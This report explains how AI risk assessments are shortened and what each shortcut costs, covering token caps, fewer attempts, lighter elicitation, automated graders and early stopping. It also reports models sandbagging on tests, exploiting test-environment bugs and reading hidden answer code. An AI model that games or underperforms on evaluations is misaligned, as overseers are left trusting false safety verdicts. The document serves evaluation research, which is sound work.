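# What Is Lost When AI Risk Assessments Are Made Faster and Cheaper

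## What an AI risk assessment does, and how it can be shortened

An AI risk assessment investigates whether an AI model could cause serious harm. The model's developer or an outside evaluator carries it out before release and often again afterwards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, notes that companies and governments base some of their most consequential release decisions partly on such assessments.

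Thorough testing takes a lot of computing and expert time, so evaluators shorten it. They stop the model earlier, run it fewer times, ask fewer questions, or let another AI model mark the answers. Whether the shortened test still gives the right verdict depends on what they cut. A *full protocol* here means the most thorough version of an assessment that evaluators can run, and is the standard of comparison. A *light protocol* is a cheaper or faster version of it, meant to give the same verdict. A *shortcut* is one saving that turns a full protocol into a light one.

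### What evaluators look for

Some tests check whether a model has dangerous abilities. Most of the safety frameworks that AI companies have published focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and advanced autonomous behaviour, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing such abilities, defines a dangerous ability as the model's capacity to advance an adversary along a path to misuse. It distinguishes this potential for harm from actual harm, which also depends on the user's intent and on any filter between the model and the user.

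Other tests concern misaligned behaviour, where a model acts against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving users or cheating on its tasks. The most serious form is scheming, which Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) defines as AI models "covertly subverting their developers in pursuit of unintended goals". The final judgement depends on both ability and behaviour. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, bases its case on misalignment partly on a claim about what its models can do covertly and partly on claims about how they are disposed to act.

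Evaluators have four main means of finding out:

- A *capability evaluation* sets the model tasks and records whether it can do them.
- A *behavioural test* puts the model in a situation and records what it chooses to do. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) reduces this to whether the model did the right thing, given a specific input.
- In *red-teaming*, people or programs actively try to make the model behave badly, and adapt their attacks to the model in front of them.
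- An *audit* is an investigation of a model or company by people who look for problems that nobody specified in advance.

### One capability evaluation from task to decision

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model could help a criminal break into a company's network. Evaluators set up a practice server with a security flaw, put a secret string of characters in a protected file, and tell the model to retrieve it. That is one *task*, and a serious evaluation has dozens. To shorten the work, evaluators can use fewer tasks or produce them from a *templated scenario*, a fixed pattern with slots for the details. They can also drop the server and ask multiple-choice questions about hacking, which are much cheaper to run and mark. Changing the format can change the score. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports that scores differed by about 5 to 20 percentage points when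 models were given otherwise identical benchmark items in multiple-choice and open-ended form. The two forms were also marked differently, so the gap reflects the whole testing procedure, not a change in the model.

The next step is *elicitation*, which means getting the model to show what it can do. Evaluators write and revise prompts, give the model tools such as a command line, build software that keeps it on task, and sometimes train it further. They also have to get past refusals, because a model that refuses to hack may still be able to. For this reason, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving outside testers in cybersecurity and biosecurity versions of its models with and without safety mitigations. Elicitation is skilled, open-ended work, so it is tempting to cut back on it. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic studies of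 AI capabilities, cites findings by the nonprofit evaluator METR that on certain tasks better elicitation made a much larger difference than moving from one model version to another.

The evaluators then run the model. Each independent run on a task is an *attempt*, and each attempt has a *token budget*, which limits how much text the model may read and write, counted in word fragments called tokens. Results vary from run to run, so evaluators make several attempts. How they should combine the results depends on the question. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds from the chance that all of them do. A customer who wants a flight booked needs every attempt to succeed, but for break-ins the chance of at least one success is usually more relevant, since an attacker can keep trying. A smaller token budget and fewer attempts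 both save computing, but they also make evaluators less likely to see the model succeed.

A *grader*, which may be a person, a program or an AI model, decides whether each output counts as success, failure or harm. In the server example, a program can check whether the answer contains the secret string. Judging whether a page of laboratory advice would help somebody grow a pathogen takes an expert. Experts are slow and expensive, so evaluators often use an AI model or a simple rule instead. Gringras re-marked responses with a simple rule that looked for refusal keywords, and found that it would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. Grading can require judgement even when the task is well defined. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the model often exploited bugs in the test environment or broke the rules of the task, and the measurement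 depended heavily on how METR detected and treated those attempts.

The developer turns the grades into a score, such as the share of tasks the model solved, and compares it with a *capability threshold*, the level of a dangerous ability at which the developer or the law requires stronger safeguards. Many company frameworks sort models into tiers this way and attach measures to each tier. Developers can act on inconclusive evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recounts that in 2025 several developers applied heightened safeguards because they could not rule out that further testing would show a model had crossed the threshold. Finally, a developer can save work by limiting which models get the full assessment. It can screen every model with a light protocol and keep the full one for those that look worrying, or it can apply the verdict on an earlier model to a new one that seems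 similar enough.

### What a failed attempt shows

If the model retrieves the secret string by breaking into the server, it can break into that server. A failure shows only that it did not succeed with those prompts and tools, within that token budget and number of attempts. It might have needed another hour, refused the task, or recognised the test and deliberately underperformed, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Anthropic also advises that when a leading model fails all of a hundred attempts, the task is usually broken.

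Evaluators have long accepted this asymmetry. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), a theoretical paper on the limits of evaluation, calls it a commonplace and quotes Barnett and Thiergart (2024), who wrote that evaluations "can establish lower bounds on AI capabilities" but not upper ones. METR (2026) had this problem with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. It chose a minimal set of 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities, but it would have needed more hard tasks to establish one. METR still concluded that the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects spanning several weeks. It based this conclusion on its own results, the trend across earlier models, and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

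Success can also mislead. In one of METR's tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that test tasks may closely resemble those developers train their models on, so a high score overstates what the model can do elsewhere. Even when a success is real, the task may differ slightly from the danger being assessed. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, gives the example of a model that finds errors evaluators planted in published laboratory protocols. This is not direct evidence that the model could help someone whose own experiment has failed.

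An assessment result therefore describes a model as tested under a particular protocol. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) points out that rates of harmful output change with the elicitation, the scoring rule, the assumed threat and the sampling, even when the model stays the same. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI now similarly wants the safety claims that outside assessors check to name the conditions they cover, their assumptions and their limits.

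### What a clean result is worth

An assessment can make two kinds of error. A *miss*, or false negative, is a dangerous ability or behaviour that the model has but the assessment does not find. A *false alarm*, or false positive, is a reported danger that is not there. *Sensitivity* is the share of dangerous cases that an assessment flags, and *specificity* is the share of harmless cases that it clears. A protocol with 95% sensitivity therefore misses 5% of dangerous cases, and one with 90% specificity raises a false alarm on 10% of harmless ones.

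These two figures, together with a *prior*, the probability of danger before the test, determine how much danger remains after a clean result:

$$P(\text{danger} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{\text{prior} \times (1 - \text{sensitivity})}{\text{prior} \times (1 - \text{sensitivity}) + (1 - \text{prior}) \times \text{specificity}}$$

The numerator is the probability that the model is dangerous but passes. The denominator adds the probability that it is harmless and passes, which gives the total probability of passing.

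Suppose the prior probability that a model is dangerous is 10% and the test's specificity is 90%. These numbers are illustrative, and no one has measured them for a real protocol. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous and 900 are harmless, and the test clears 810 of the harmless ones. If sensitivity is 95%, the test also clears five dangerous models, so the chance that a cleared model is dangerous is 5 in 815, or about 0.6%. If a shortcut reduces sensitivity to 60% and leaves specificity unchanged, 40 dangerous models pass, and the chance rises to 40 in 850, or about 4.7%. The evaluator sees the same clean result in both cases, but the risk that a cleared model is dangerous is nearly eight times as high with the shortcut.

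Whether that changes the decision depends on the stakes. Kaur calculates the odds of danger after a test by multiplying the odds before it by the likelihood ratio, which for a clean result is (1 − sensitivity) divided by specificity. In the example, the odds start at 1 to 9. A clean result from the more sensitive protocol divides them by 18, to 1 to 162, while one from the light protocol divides them by 2.25, to about 1 to 20. Kaur then considers a regulator for whom releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay. Such a regulator should allow release only when the odds of danger are 1 to 100 or lower. Only a clean result from the more sensitive protocol meets that standard.

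Overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, drops only from 90.5% to 87% in the example, even though the number of misses increases eightfold. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) warns of the same effect in tools that predict risky actions. When most cases are harmless, correct verdicts on them can keep accuracy high despite many misses. Sensitivity alone is not enough either, because a test that flags every model has perfect sensitivity but is useless.

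In practice, evaluators seldom know the sensitivity of their protocols. To estimate it, they need to test the protocol on a *known-positive model*, one they know has the ability or flaw in question, and measure how often the protocol finds it. Kaur observes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the detection rate.

### The case for cheaper tests

There are still good reasons to shorten assessments. One is that new models arrive quickly. METR published its summary on Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026, and its summary on Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later. It had ten business days of access to each model. For Mythos 5.1, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran only a few tests itself. For Opus 5.5, it used five tasks. A three-month protocol would not have produced a report on either model in time for its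 release. Companies also fear falling behind less cautious competitors if they delay, and press reports have described shortened testing at OpenAI.

Qualified evaluators are scarce as well. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) named three that the company was working with (METR, SecureBio and Accenture) and mentioned early discussions with several others. Most outsiders also cannot run some of the full protocols. To find out how dangerous an attacker could make its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI trained the model further for harmful uses. It asked outside assessors to review the method instead of repeating the work, because few organisations beyond the major AI companies have the infrastructure and expertise.

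A cheap test can also be run on far more models. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for harmful capabilities, runs standard benchmarks on each new release, and its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* holds reports on 78 models. Some tests could be made much cheaper. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) found that about ten well-chosen items were enough for several safety benchmarks, at 1 to 3% of the usual cost.

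Wider coverage can outweigh a loss of sensitivity. Suppose an evaluator has 100 models to assess, ten of them dangerous, and can afford ten full assessments or a light protocol, at a tenth of the cost, for every model. With the figures used above, full assessments of ten models picked at random would find about one dangerous model on average. The light protocol, used on all 100, would find six and raise nine false alarms, which a second check could identify. The light protocol does better here only because the other 90 models would otherwise go untested. When a developer has a single model to decide on and could afford the full protocol, the light one is more likely to miss a danger and adds no coverage.

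The same goes for a model's checkpoints, the versions a developer saves during training. Frequent, cheap tests can show when a dangerous ability or a bad habit first appears, while there is still time to change the training. But if developers run the same tests on many checkpoints and adjust the training until most of them pass, the version they release is bound to pass, and its clean result is much weaker evidence that the model is safe. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raised this concern about Anthropic's account of testing Claude 4.

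How much a shortcut costs therefore depends on the type of error it adds and on whether anyone follows up. The main shortcuts and their likely errors are these:

| Shortcut | What it saves | Error it could add |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller token budget | Computing and waiting time | Misses, when the model runs out of room before it finishes |
| Fewer attempts per task | Computing | Misses of abilities that appear only in some runs |
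| Less elicitation | Skilled engineering, extra training | Misses of abilities behind refusals, weak prompts or poor tools |
| Fewer test items | Computing, writing and grading | Misses of rare behaviour; noisier scores, which can err either way |
| Templated scenarios | Time to write realistic situations | Misses of whatever lies outside the pattern |
| Automated grader | Expert time | Misses and false alarms |
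| Question tests in place of trials with people | Recruiting and supervising participants | False alarms if knowledge does not turn into practical help; misses if the questions leave that help out |
| Shorter audit with less access | Staff time, disclosure of confidential material | Misses |
| Screening first, or reusing earlier results | Full assessments of most models | Misses among the models that never get a full assessment |

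## Smaller compute budgets and fewer attempts per task

The simplest way to make a capability evaluation cheaper is to stop each run sooner or to run each task fewer times. This requires changing only two settings, with no new tasks or software. Evaluators have good reason to want the saving. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* puts the cost of one public leaderboard, covering nine models and nine benchmarks, at about $40,000. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists prices of $460 to $2,270 for a single pass by a leading model through software benchmarks of about 500 tasks each. Ten attempts per task would cost roughly ten times as much.

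### How a token cap turns unfinished work into failure

When a model reaches its token budget, the evaluation software stops it and the grader marks whatever it has produced. In the practice-server task, a model that has found the security flaw and is halfway through exploiting it gets the same zero as a model that never found the flaw, so someone who reads the score later can't tell which happened.

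A tight token limit can make a model fail a task it could otherwise solve, but a success under the limit is still full evidence of capability. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) normally allows 2.5 million tokens per task on its suite of short hacking exercises. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest exercises on every attempt within that limit, so the limit did not lower its score on them. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved only five of the six on every attempt, but when AISI removed the limit, the model solved the sixth every time as well.

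When token budgets shrink, AI agents fail long tasks first. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) compares how long a task takes a skilled human with the fewest tokens any AI agent needed to solve it, across 211 software tasks from METR and 78 hacking tasks of its own. The relationship follows a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. A cap that is ample for a ten-minute task can therefore be far too small for a ten-hour one. AISI's simulated attack on a company network, *The Last Ones*, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, so evaluators using the usual 2.5 million would have concluded that no model could do it.

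This complicates risk assessment because a real intrusion takes a long chain of steps, which makes it more like the tasks a cap cuts short than the ones it doesn't affect. However, AISI found considerable variation around the trend and has tested it only on software and hacking.

### What larger budgets revealed in hacking tests

In March 2026 AISI and Irregular, an AI security company, published a joint study of how much their usual limits had led them to underestimate models' abilities. Each ran part of its private collection of hacking tasks with much higher limits. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, where a turn is one round of acting and seeing the result. Models can hold only a limited amount of text at once, so the software compressed the record of earlier work to let them continue. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports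 that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more from the higher limits than older ones did.

Each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Each further gain of that size therefore takes twice as many extra tokens as the last, and there is no obvious budget at which to stop. AISI describes a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. The choice of budget could determine whether that model falls above or below a capability threshold.

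Even at 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 for an average run and less than $60 for the most expensive. Most of Irregular's runs cost from under $1 to $20, though a few on hard tasks approached $100. At $10 a run, five attempts on each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550. A developer deciding whether to release a frontier model would save very little money by setting a lower token cap on tests like these. AISI acknowledges that all the tasks involved hacking, and that the samples were large enough to show the trend but too small to estimate the success rates precisely.

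The effect looks even larger when AISI converts scores into a *time horizon*, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a given reliability (AISI uses 80%). In the July analysis, raising the cap from 2.5 to 50 million tokens increased the best models' estimated horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours, and another recent model's from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. For models from the past year, the upward trend in time horizons was also about 60% steeper at the higher cap, so the lower cap made progress look slower.

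The 14-hour figure is uncertain. In the spring, the longest exercise in the suite took 12 hours, and only six took eight hours or more. Unless AISI had added longer ones by July, 14 hours is an extrapolation beyond anything the models attempted. AISI's earlier article said that without the 2.5-million cap, success rates were too high to calculate a horizon. There is good evidence that the cap greatly reduces the measured horizon, but it is much less certain whether the reduction is by a factor of seven or a factor of four.

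AISI keeps the 2.5-million cap for tracking trends and acknowledges that it understates what models can do. A common cap makes models comparable over time and keeps scores from reaching the maximum. This is a reasonable use of a light protocol, but it would be a mistake to read the resulting score as the most a model can do.

### Beyond hacking: where more tokens help and where they don't

The fullest comparison so far comes mostly from AISI staff. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models budgets that were mostly far above the usual ones. The models were Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 from Anthropic and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 from OpenAI. They worked on five benchmarks:

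- TerminalBench, 86 tasks carried out on a command line
- SWE-Bench Pro, 100 real software engineering problems
- FrontierMath, 12 problems in advanced mathematics
- Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), 100 expert-level questions from many fields
- HealthBench, 100 difficult medical conversations, graded against criteria written by doctors

They also reanalysed AISI's earlier runs of ten models on 71 hacking exercises, capped at 50 million tokens, and of five models on The Last Ones, capped at 100 million.

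On the five main benchmarks, each model made five attempts at every task under each of two conditions. In one, the software reported after each answer whether it was correct, and the run ended at the first correct answer. In the other, the software confirmed only that the answer had been saved. In both conditions, the model could revise and resubmit until it ran out of tokens or an AI judge found that it had given essentially the same answer three times in a row.

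The table shows how much the average score rose between the budget other evaluators normally use and the budget in this study. Where published budgets vary, the baseline is the largest one. Gains are in percentage points, except for HealthBench, which has its own point scale.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Gain when told if correct | Gain when not told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
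| TerminalBench | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | +1.2 | +1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | +11.9 | +11.4 |
| HLE | 64,000 | 5 million | +15.5 | +8.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | +0.5 | +0.1 |

Testing at the usual budgets therefore considerably understates what models can do on FrontierMath and HLE. The FrontierMath result is shaky, though, because with only 12 problems each one is worth more than eight percentage points, and the gains varied between models by about as much as the average gain.

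HealthBench is the clearest case of a token cap that doesn't reduce performance. All six models stopped improving within 16,000 tokens, and giving them 600 times as many made almost no difference, probably because a model answering a medical question has nothing to check its answer against. AISI observes that extra computing helps most where an agent can test its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit, and helps little where feedback is weak. McFadyen and colleagues also leave open the possibility that the grader couldn't recognise better answers or that their software didn't suit the task.

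Raising the token cap also did almost nothing for scores on SWE-Bench Pro, but for a different reason. Without feedback, 92% of runs ended because the model kept repeating its answer, and only 8% used up their tokens. With feedback, only 0.3% of runs used up their tokens. The models usually stopped producing new answers long before they reached the cap. Different prompts or tools might produce new answers, but raising the cap alone would add little.

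TerminalBench scores depend more on the token budget than SWE-Bench Pro scores do, although the two look similar in the table. Going from 7.3 to 10 million tokens, an increase of just 37%, added 1.3 points. At that pace, a tenfold increase would add about nine points, compared with one point for SWE-Bench Pro. More than a third of the unsuccessful TerminalBench runs also ended because they ran out of tokens.

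Two accounts of the same work report different gains from larger token budgets on the two software benchmarks. AISI states that going from 1 to 10 million tokens raised performance by about 25%, without saying whether it means percentage points or a relative increase. McFadyen and colleagues report gains of 1.3 and 0.3 points and conclude that the usual budgets for these benchmarks are already fairly large. The different starting points help to explain the discrepancy. AISI measures from 1 million tokens, near the bottom of the range of published budgets, while McFadyen and colleagues measure from the top, and most of the improvement happens in between.

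Which figure applies depends on the evaluation. TerminalBench sets time limits, not token limits, and these vary by task from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours. McFadyen and colleagues converted them to tokens by measuring how many tokens their own runs had used by each limit. The 7.3 million figure corresponds to the 3.3-hour limit, but the median limit is 15 minutes, so on most tasks a model under the standard rules gets far fewer tokens. Readers often can't check what budget a model had, because 69% of 61 published sources on the seven benchmarks omitted the token budget and 56% omitted the number of attempts per task.

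A cap that was high enough last year may also be too low now. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the newer ones generally kept improving at larger budgets. On the hacking exercises, newer models solved many more tasks reliably, especially hard ones. But AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on 10 to 30% of tasks.

### Telling the model whether it is right

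An obvious objection to these results is that the models were told after each attempt whether their answer was correct, so they could keep guessing until they got it right. Most people who use a model have no such way to check its answers. If the gains from larger budgets came from this feedback, they would reflect repeated guessing.

On HLE, where a model can submit many short answers, removing feedback cut the gain by nearly half, from 15.5 points to 8.3. It hardly changed the gain on FrontierMath and made no meaningful difference on the software benchmarks. Feedback had a larger effect on how much resubmitting helped. On HLE, further submissions raised the share of solved questions by 25 points when the model was told it was wrong and by 9 points when it wasn't. On SWE-Bench Pro, the increase was 16 points with feedback and 13 without.

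The condition without feedback was still scored generously. A run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct, even if the model later replaced that answer with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or only the last answer, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then moved away from it, and didn't fall on SWE-Bench Pro. The main figures therefore measure how often a run produced a correct answer at any point. A user would still have to pick out that answer, although a small pilot suggested that an AI model can often do this.

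How much feedback an evaluator should allow depends on the danger being assessed. Someone attacking a network can see whether a stolen password works. In all of AISI's hacking runs, the model received confirmation when it had succeeded, which is fairly realistic, though a real defender might notice the failed attempts. Someone following a model's advice on growing a pathogen can't quickly tell whether it worked and may lose weeks to each mistake, so a test that corrected the model after every answer would overstate that danger.

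### How many attempts are enough

If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, the chance that it fails all *k* of them is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *k* times, which gives

$$P(\text{at least one success in } k \text{ attempts}) = 1-(1-p)^k$$

If a model succeeds at an attack in 5% of attempts, evaluators who make five attempts have about a 77% chance of seeing it fail every time. An attacker who makes fifty attempts has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

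A few failures are weak evidence of a low success rate. By the same formula, five failures in a row are compatible with a rate as high as 45% at the usual 95% confidence level. Evaluators would need 59 straight failures to rule out a rate of 5%.

Running fewer attempts loses little information when a model nearly always succeeds. On December 1, 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network, which has stronger defences than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run with their safeguards off, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra solved it 12 times out of 12 (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026), so a single attempt would have led to the same verdict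 on that model. The zero for GPT-5.6 Sol is weaker evidence, because even twelve straight failures would be compatible with a true success rate of 22%.

At intermediate success rates, the number of attempts can decide the outcome. Earlier in the year, Mythos Preview had solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second network, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. At a true success rate of 30%, a single attempt fails 70% of the time, three attempts all fail 34% of the time, and five all fail 17% of the time. No model had completed Cooling Tower before, so an evaluator who made one attempt would most likely have reported that no model could yet complete it.

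#### When attempts are not independent

The formula assumes that the chance of success is the same on every attempt and that one attempt doesn't affect the next. Using an average over many tasks as *p* breaks the first assumption. Suppose a model succeeds in 5% of its runs across 100 tasks. If every task has a 5% chance of success, fifty attempts at each will solve about 92 of them. If the model always solves five tasks and never the other 95, fifty attempts will still solve five. The average is the same in both cases, so evaluators have to estimate *p* for each task.

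Repeated attempts can also fail for the same reason. If the model refuses the request, lacks a tool or faces a broken task, it will probably fail the fiftieth time as it did the first, and repeating the attempt makes a success rate of zero look more reliable than it is. An attacker's attempts aren't independent either. Attackers do better than the formula predicts if they learn from each failure, and worse if their first failure alerts the defenders.

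More attempts also give a grader more chances to pass a wrong answer. McFadyen and colleagues checked their AI grader on HLE against two stronger models and found that it wrongly passed about 0.05% of incorrect answers. That error rate could produce a false success on at most 0.5% of questions over ten attempts and 4.9% over a hundred, which is too little to explain their results. Their HealthBench grader was much noisier. They argue that its scores were too low as often as too high, so the errors cancel out. This is true of an average, but a score based on the best of ten attempts favors answers that were graded too high. Some of the apparent benefit of repeated attempts on HealthBench may therefore come from grading errors.

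#### One long run or several short ones

Longer attempts and more attempts both use up the compute budget, so evaluators often have to trade one for the other. McFadyen and colleagues compared a single long run with ten runs a tenth as long. At the largest budgets, the ten short runs scored higher on average on every benchmark. Their lead was 28 points on HealthBench and 19 on HLE, but only 6 on TerminalBench and 3 on SWE-Bench Pro and FrontierMath.

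At smaller budgets, one long run did better than ten short ones on tasks where the model had to build up work step by step. Ten short runs did better only once the total budget reached 23 to 30 million tokens on SWE-Bench Pro and 5 to 10 million on TerminalBench. On FrontierMath, the three newest models still did better with one long run even at the highest budget. Evaluators can therefore shorten each run and add attempts for questions that a model answers in one go. For hacking and other long tasks, splitting a modest budget across ten runs is likely to leave all of them unfinished.

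#### Letting the results set the number of attempts

Evaluators can also decide during testing how many attempts to run. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes a program, optstop, that repeats a task until the estimated success rate is precise enough or has stopped changing. In AISI's tests, this cut between 57% and 97% of the planned runs without affecting the scores.

The tests used public benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, science and writing, where the aim is an accurate average. For a dangerous ability, the aim may be to find out whether the model ever succeeds. AISI warns that stopping early is most dangerous when successes are rare, because a single success can be what the test is meant to find. The program requires more data when the estimated success rate drops below 1%. An attack that works 3% of the time is above that threshold but still easy to miss, so evaluators would need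 to set the precision target with such attacks in mind.

### Finding out whether a budget is large enough

Evaluators can get some idea of what a cap is hiding from the runs they already have. They plot the share of successes against the number of tokens used and see whether the curve is still rising when the cap cuts it off. McFadyen and colleagues turn this into a number. With *y* as the score at a given budget, they calculate

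$$g = \frac{y(\text{cap}) - y(\text{cap}/2)}{\log_{10} 2}$$

The numerator is what the last doubling of the budget added. Dividing by the logarithm of 2, about 0.3, converts this gain into growth per tenfold increase in budget. They treat a curve as levelling off when *g* is below one percentage point, which means the last doubling added less than 0.3 points.

By this test, all ten models were still improving on the hacking exercises at 50 million tokens, and all six were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million. On The Last Ones, three of five were still improving at 100 million. The other two had levelled off, but a plateau can mean different things. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was stuck near the bottom, apparently because it couldn't do more, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the attack.

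The test's reliability depends on the number of runs. On FrontierMath each model had 60 runs per condition, so one late success adds 1.7 points to the score and 5.5 to *g*, far above the threshold. On the hacking exercises, with 355 runs per model, one late success adds just under one point to *g*. A small evaluation can therefore show growth or a plateau by chance. A plateau also doesn't rule out gains at larger budgets, as with The Last Ones, which no model finished on less than 30 million tokens.

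A curve can also flatten because models stop before their time runs out. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 665 runs by seven models on AutoLab, a set of research engineering tasks lasting 2 to 12 hours. In 66% of the runs, the model ended the run itself, typically after about a third of its time. This accounted for 28% of the late flattening in the average score. After one run stopped, other runs by the same model on the same task, with similar scores at that moment, gained another 4.8 points out of 100. On a second benchmark, FrontierSWE, they gained 7.2. Restarting the task whenever the model stopped early added 4.4 points on AutoLab and 3.5 on FrontierSWE without raising the official budget, because the restarts used the time left over.

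AISI is now working on "minimum informative budgets", which it would set by checking whether the hardest tasks a model can solve still change as the budget grows. This would give evaluators a principled reason to accept a smaller cap on some tests.

#### Cost per success

Irregular proposes a different guide, *cost per success*, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. With a very small cap, this figure is high because almost no runs succeed. It falls as the cap rises and more runs finish, then climbs again when most of the extra money goes to runs that have already gone wrong. The curves that AISI and Irregular drew for their hard tasks have this shape, and AISI suggests using the lowest point to measure ability without overspending.

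The cap with the lowest cost per success can miss successes that a larger cap would find. Suppose 100 runs cost $100 in total at a small cap and produce two successes, or $50 each. At a medium cap they cost $400 and produce 20, or $20 each. At a large cap they cost $1,000 and produce 25, or $40 each. The medium cap has the lowest cost per success, but it misses a fifth of the successes found at the large cap. Its $20 figure is the right one for judging whether an attack would be profitable for a criminal on a tight budget. But a well-funded attacker will pay $40 or far more for a break-in, so evaluators who want to know whether the model can do something at all have to test above the medium cap.

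### Stopping runs that look lost

A less drastic way to save compute is to keep the large budget but end individual runs once their outcome seems clear. Stopping runs that haven't improved for a while works badly, though. Zheng and colleagues found that a stalled run was less likely to improve in the next stretch, but when it did improve, the jump was as large as in other runs. How far the run lagged behind others on the same task predicted the size of the jump. A rule based on stalling therefore ends runs that have a lot left to gain along with those that have almost nothing.

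In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a program to recognise failing runs from the internal activity of three small models as they worked on a crafting game and a simulated online shop. The evaluator chooses what share of the runs that would succeed must be allowed to finish, and the program stops as many failing runs as it can. It saved between 25% and 60% of the tokens when it had to keep 90% of successful runs, and between 14% and 45% when it had to keep 95%.

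For dangerous abilities, it is hard to prove that the program rarely stops runs that would have succeeded. To certify with 95% confidence that it keeps 99% of successes, evaluators need at least 299 successful runs, none of which it would have stopped. A test for a rare and dangerous ability may never produce that many. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators often don't have.

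EarlyEval, a system that Shi and colleagues published in September 2026, predicts how a run will end from the agent's visible behavior, such as repeated actions, error messages and how long ago it last edited a file. It learns from recorded runs of earlier agents on the same benchmark. One predictor predicts success and another predicts failure, and the system stops the run as soon as either is confident enough. Shi and colleagues tested it on each agent in turn after training it on all the others, using more than 21,000 runs on three benchmarks.

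On SWE-bench Verified, EarlyEval stopped about 35% of runs early and judged 95% of those correctly. It saved 26% of the steps and about 30% of the tokens, and changed agents' scores by an average of 1.1 percentage points. The ranking of the 16 agents hardly changed. For a team that tests its agent after every small modification, these savings are well worth the small loss of accuracy.

EarlyEval was less accurate on TerminalBench. When the training data contained no runs by the same model, about one in ten of the runs that EarlyEval ended as failures would have succeeded. Agents' scores fell by two points on average, but those of two of the three strongest agents fell by 3.6 and 4.6 points. On all three benchmarks, the leading agents scored lower with EarlyEval than without it.

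This is the wrong direction for a risk assessment to err in. The predictor learned to recognize failure from earlier agents, and a new model may be dangerous because it recovers from situations where they got stuck. A loss of two to five points hardly matters when a model solves 60% of the tasks, but it could remove most of the evidence of capability when the model solves 5%. Shi and colleagues don't recommend EarlyEval for final scores, and it can't work on a new benchmark that has no past runs to learn from.

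Evaluators who worry mainly about missing a success could use only the success predictor. Its mistakes would be false alarms, which they could check by letting the run finish. Using only this predictor would still save about 11% of the steps on SWE-bench Verified. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of complicated tool use, its confidence was almost never high enough to stop a run, so nearly all the savings came from predicting failure.

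## Less work on drawing out a model's abilities

A larger token budget doesn't help a model that refuses the task or has no way to run the code it writes. Evaluators need the other parts of elicitation to remove these obstacles, and those parts mostly require skilled labour.

Besides writing prompts and providing tools, evaluators choose a *scaffold*, the software that runs the model as an agent by passing it the result of each action and asking for the next one. A simple scaffold called ReAct does little more than repeat this loop. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (METR, 2026) describes METR's own scaffold, Triframe, which adds a round of deliberation before every action. One copy of the model suggests a strategy, several others propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. Triframe then carries out the action with the highest rating.

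Evaluators can also ask the developer for a *helpful-only* version of the model, which OpenAI defines as one that answers any request, even a harmful one. The most demanding step is *fine-tuning* the model (training it further) to find out what an attacker could get from it the same way.

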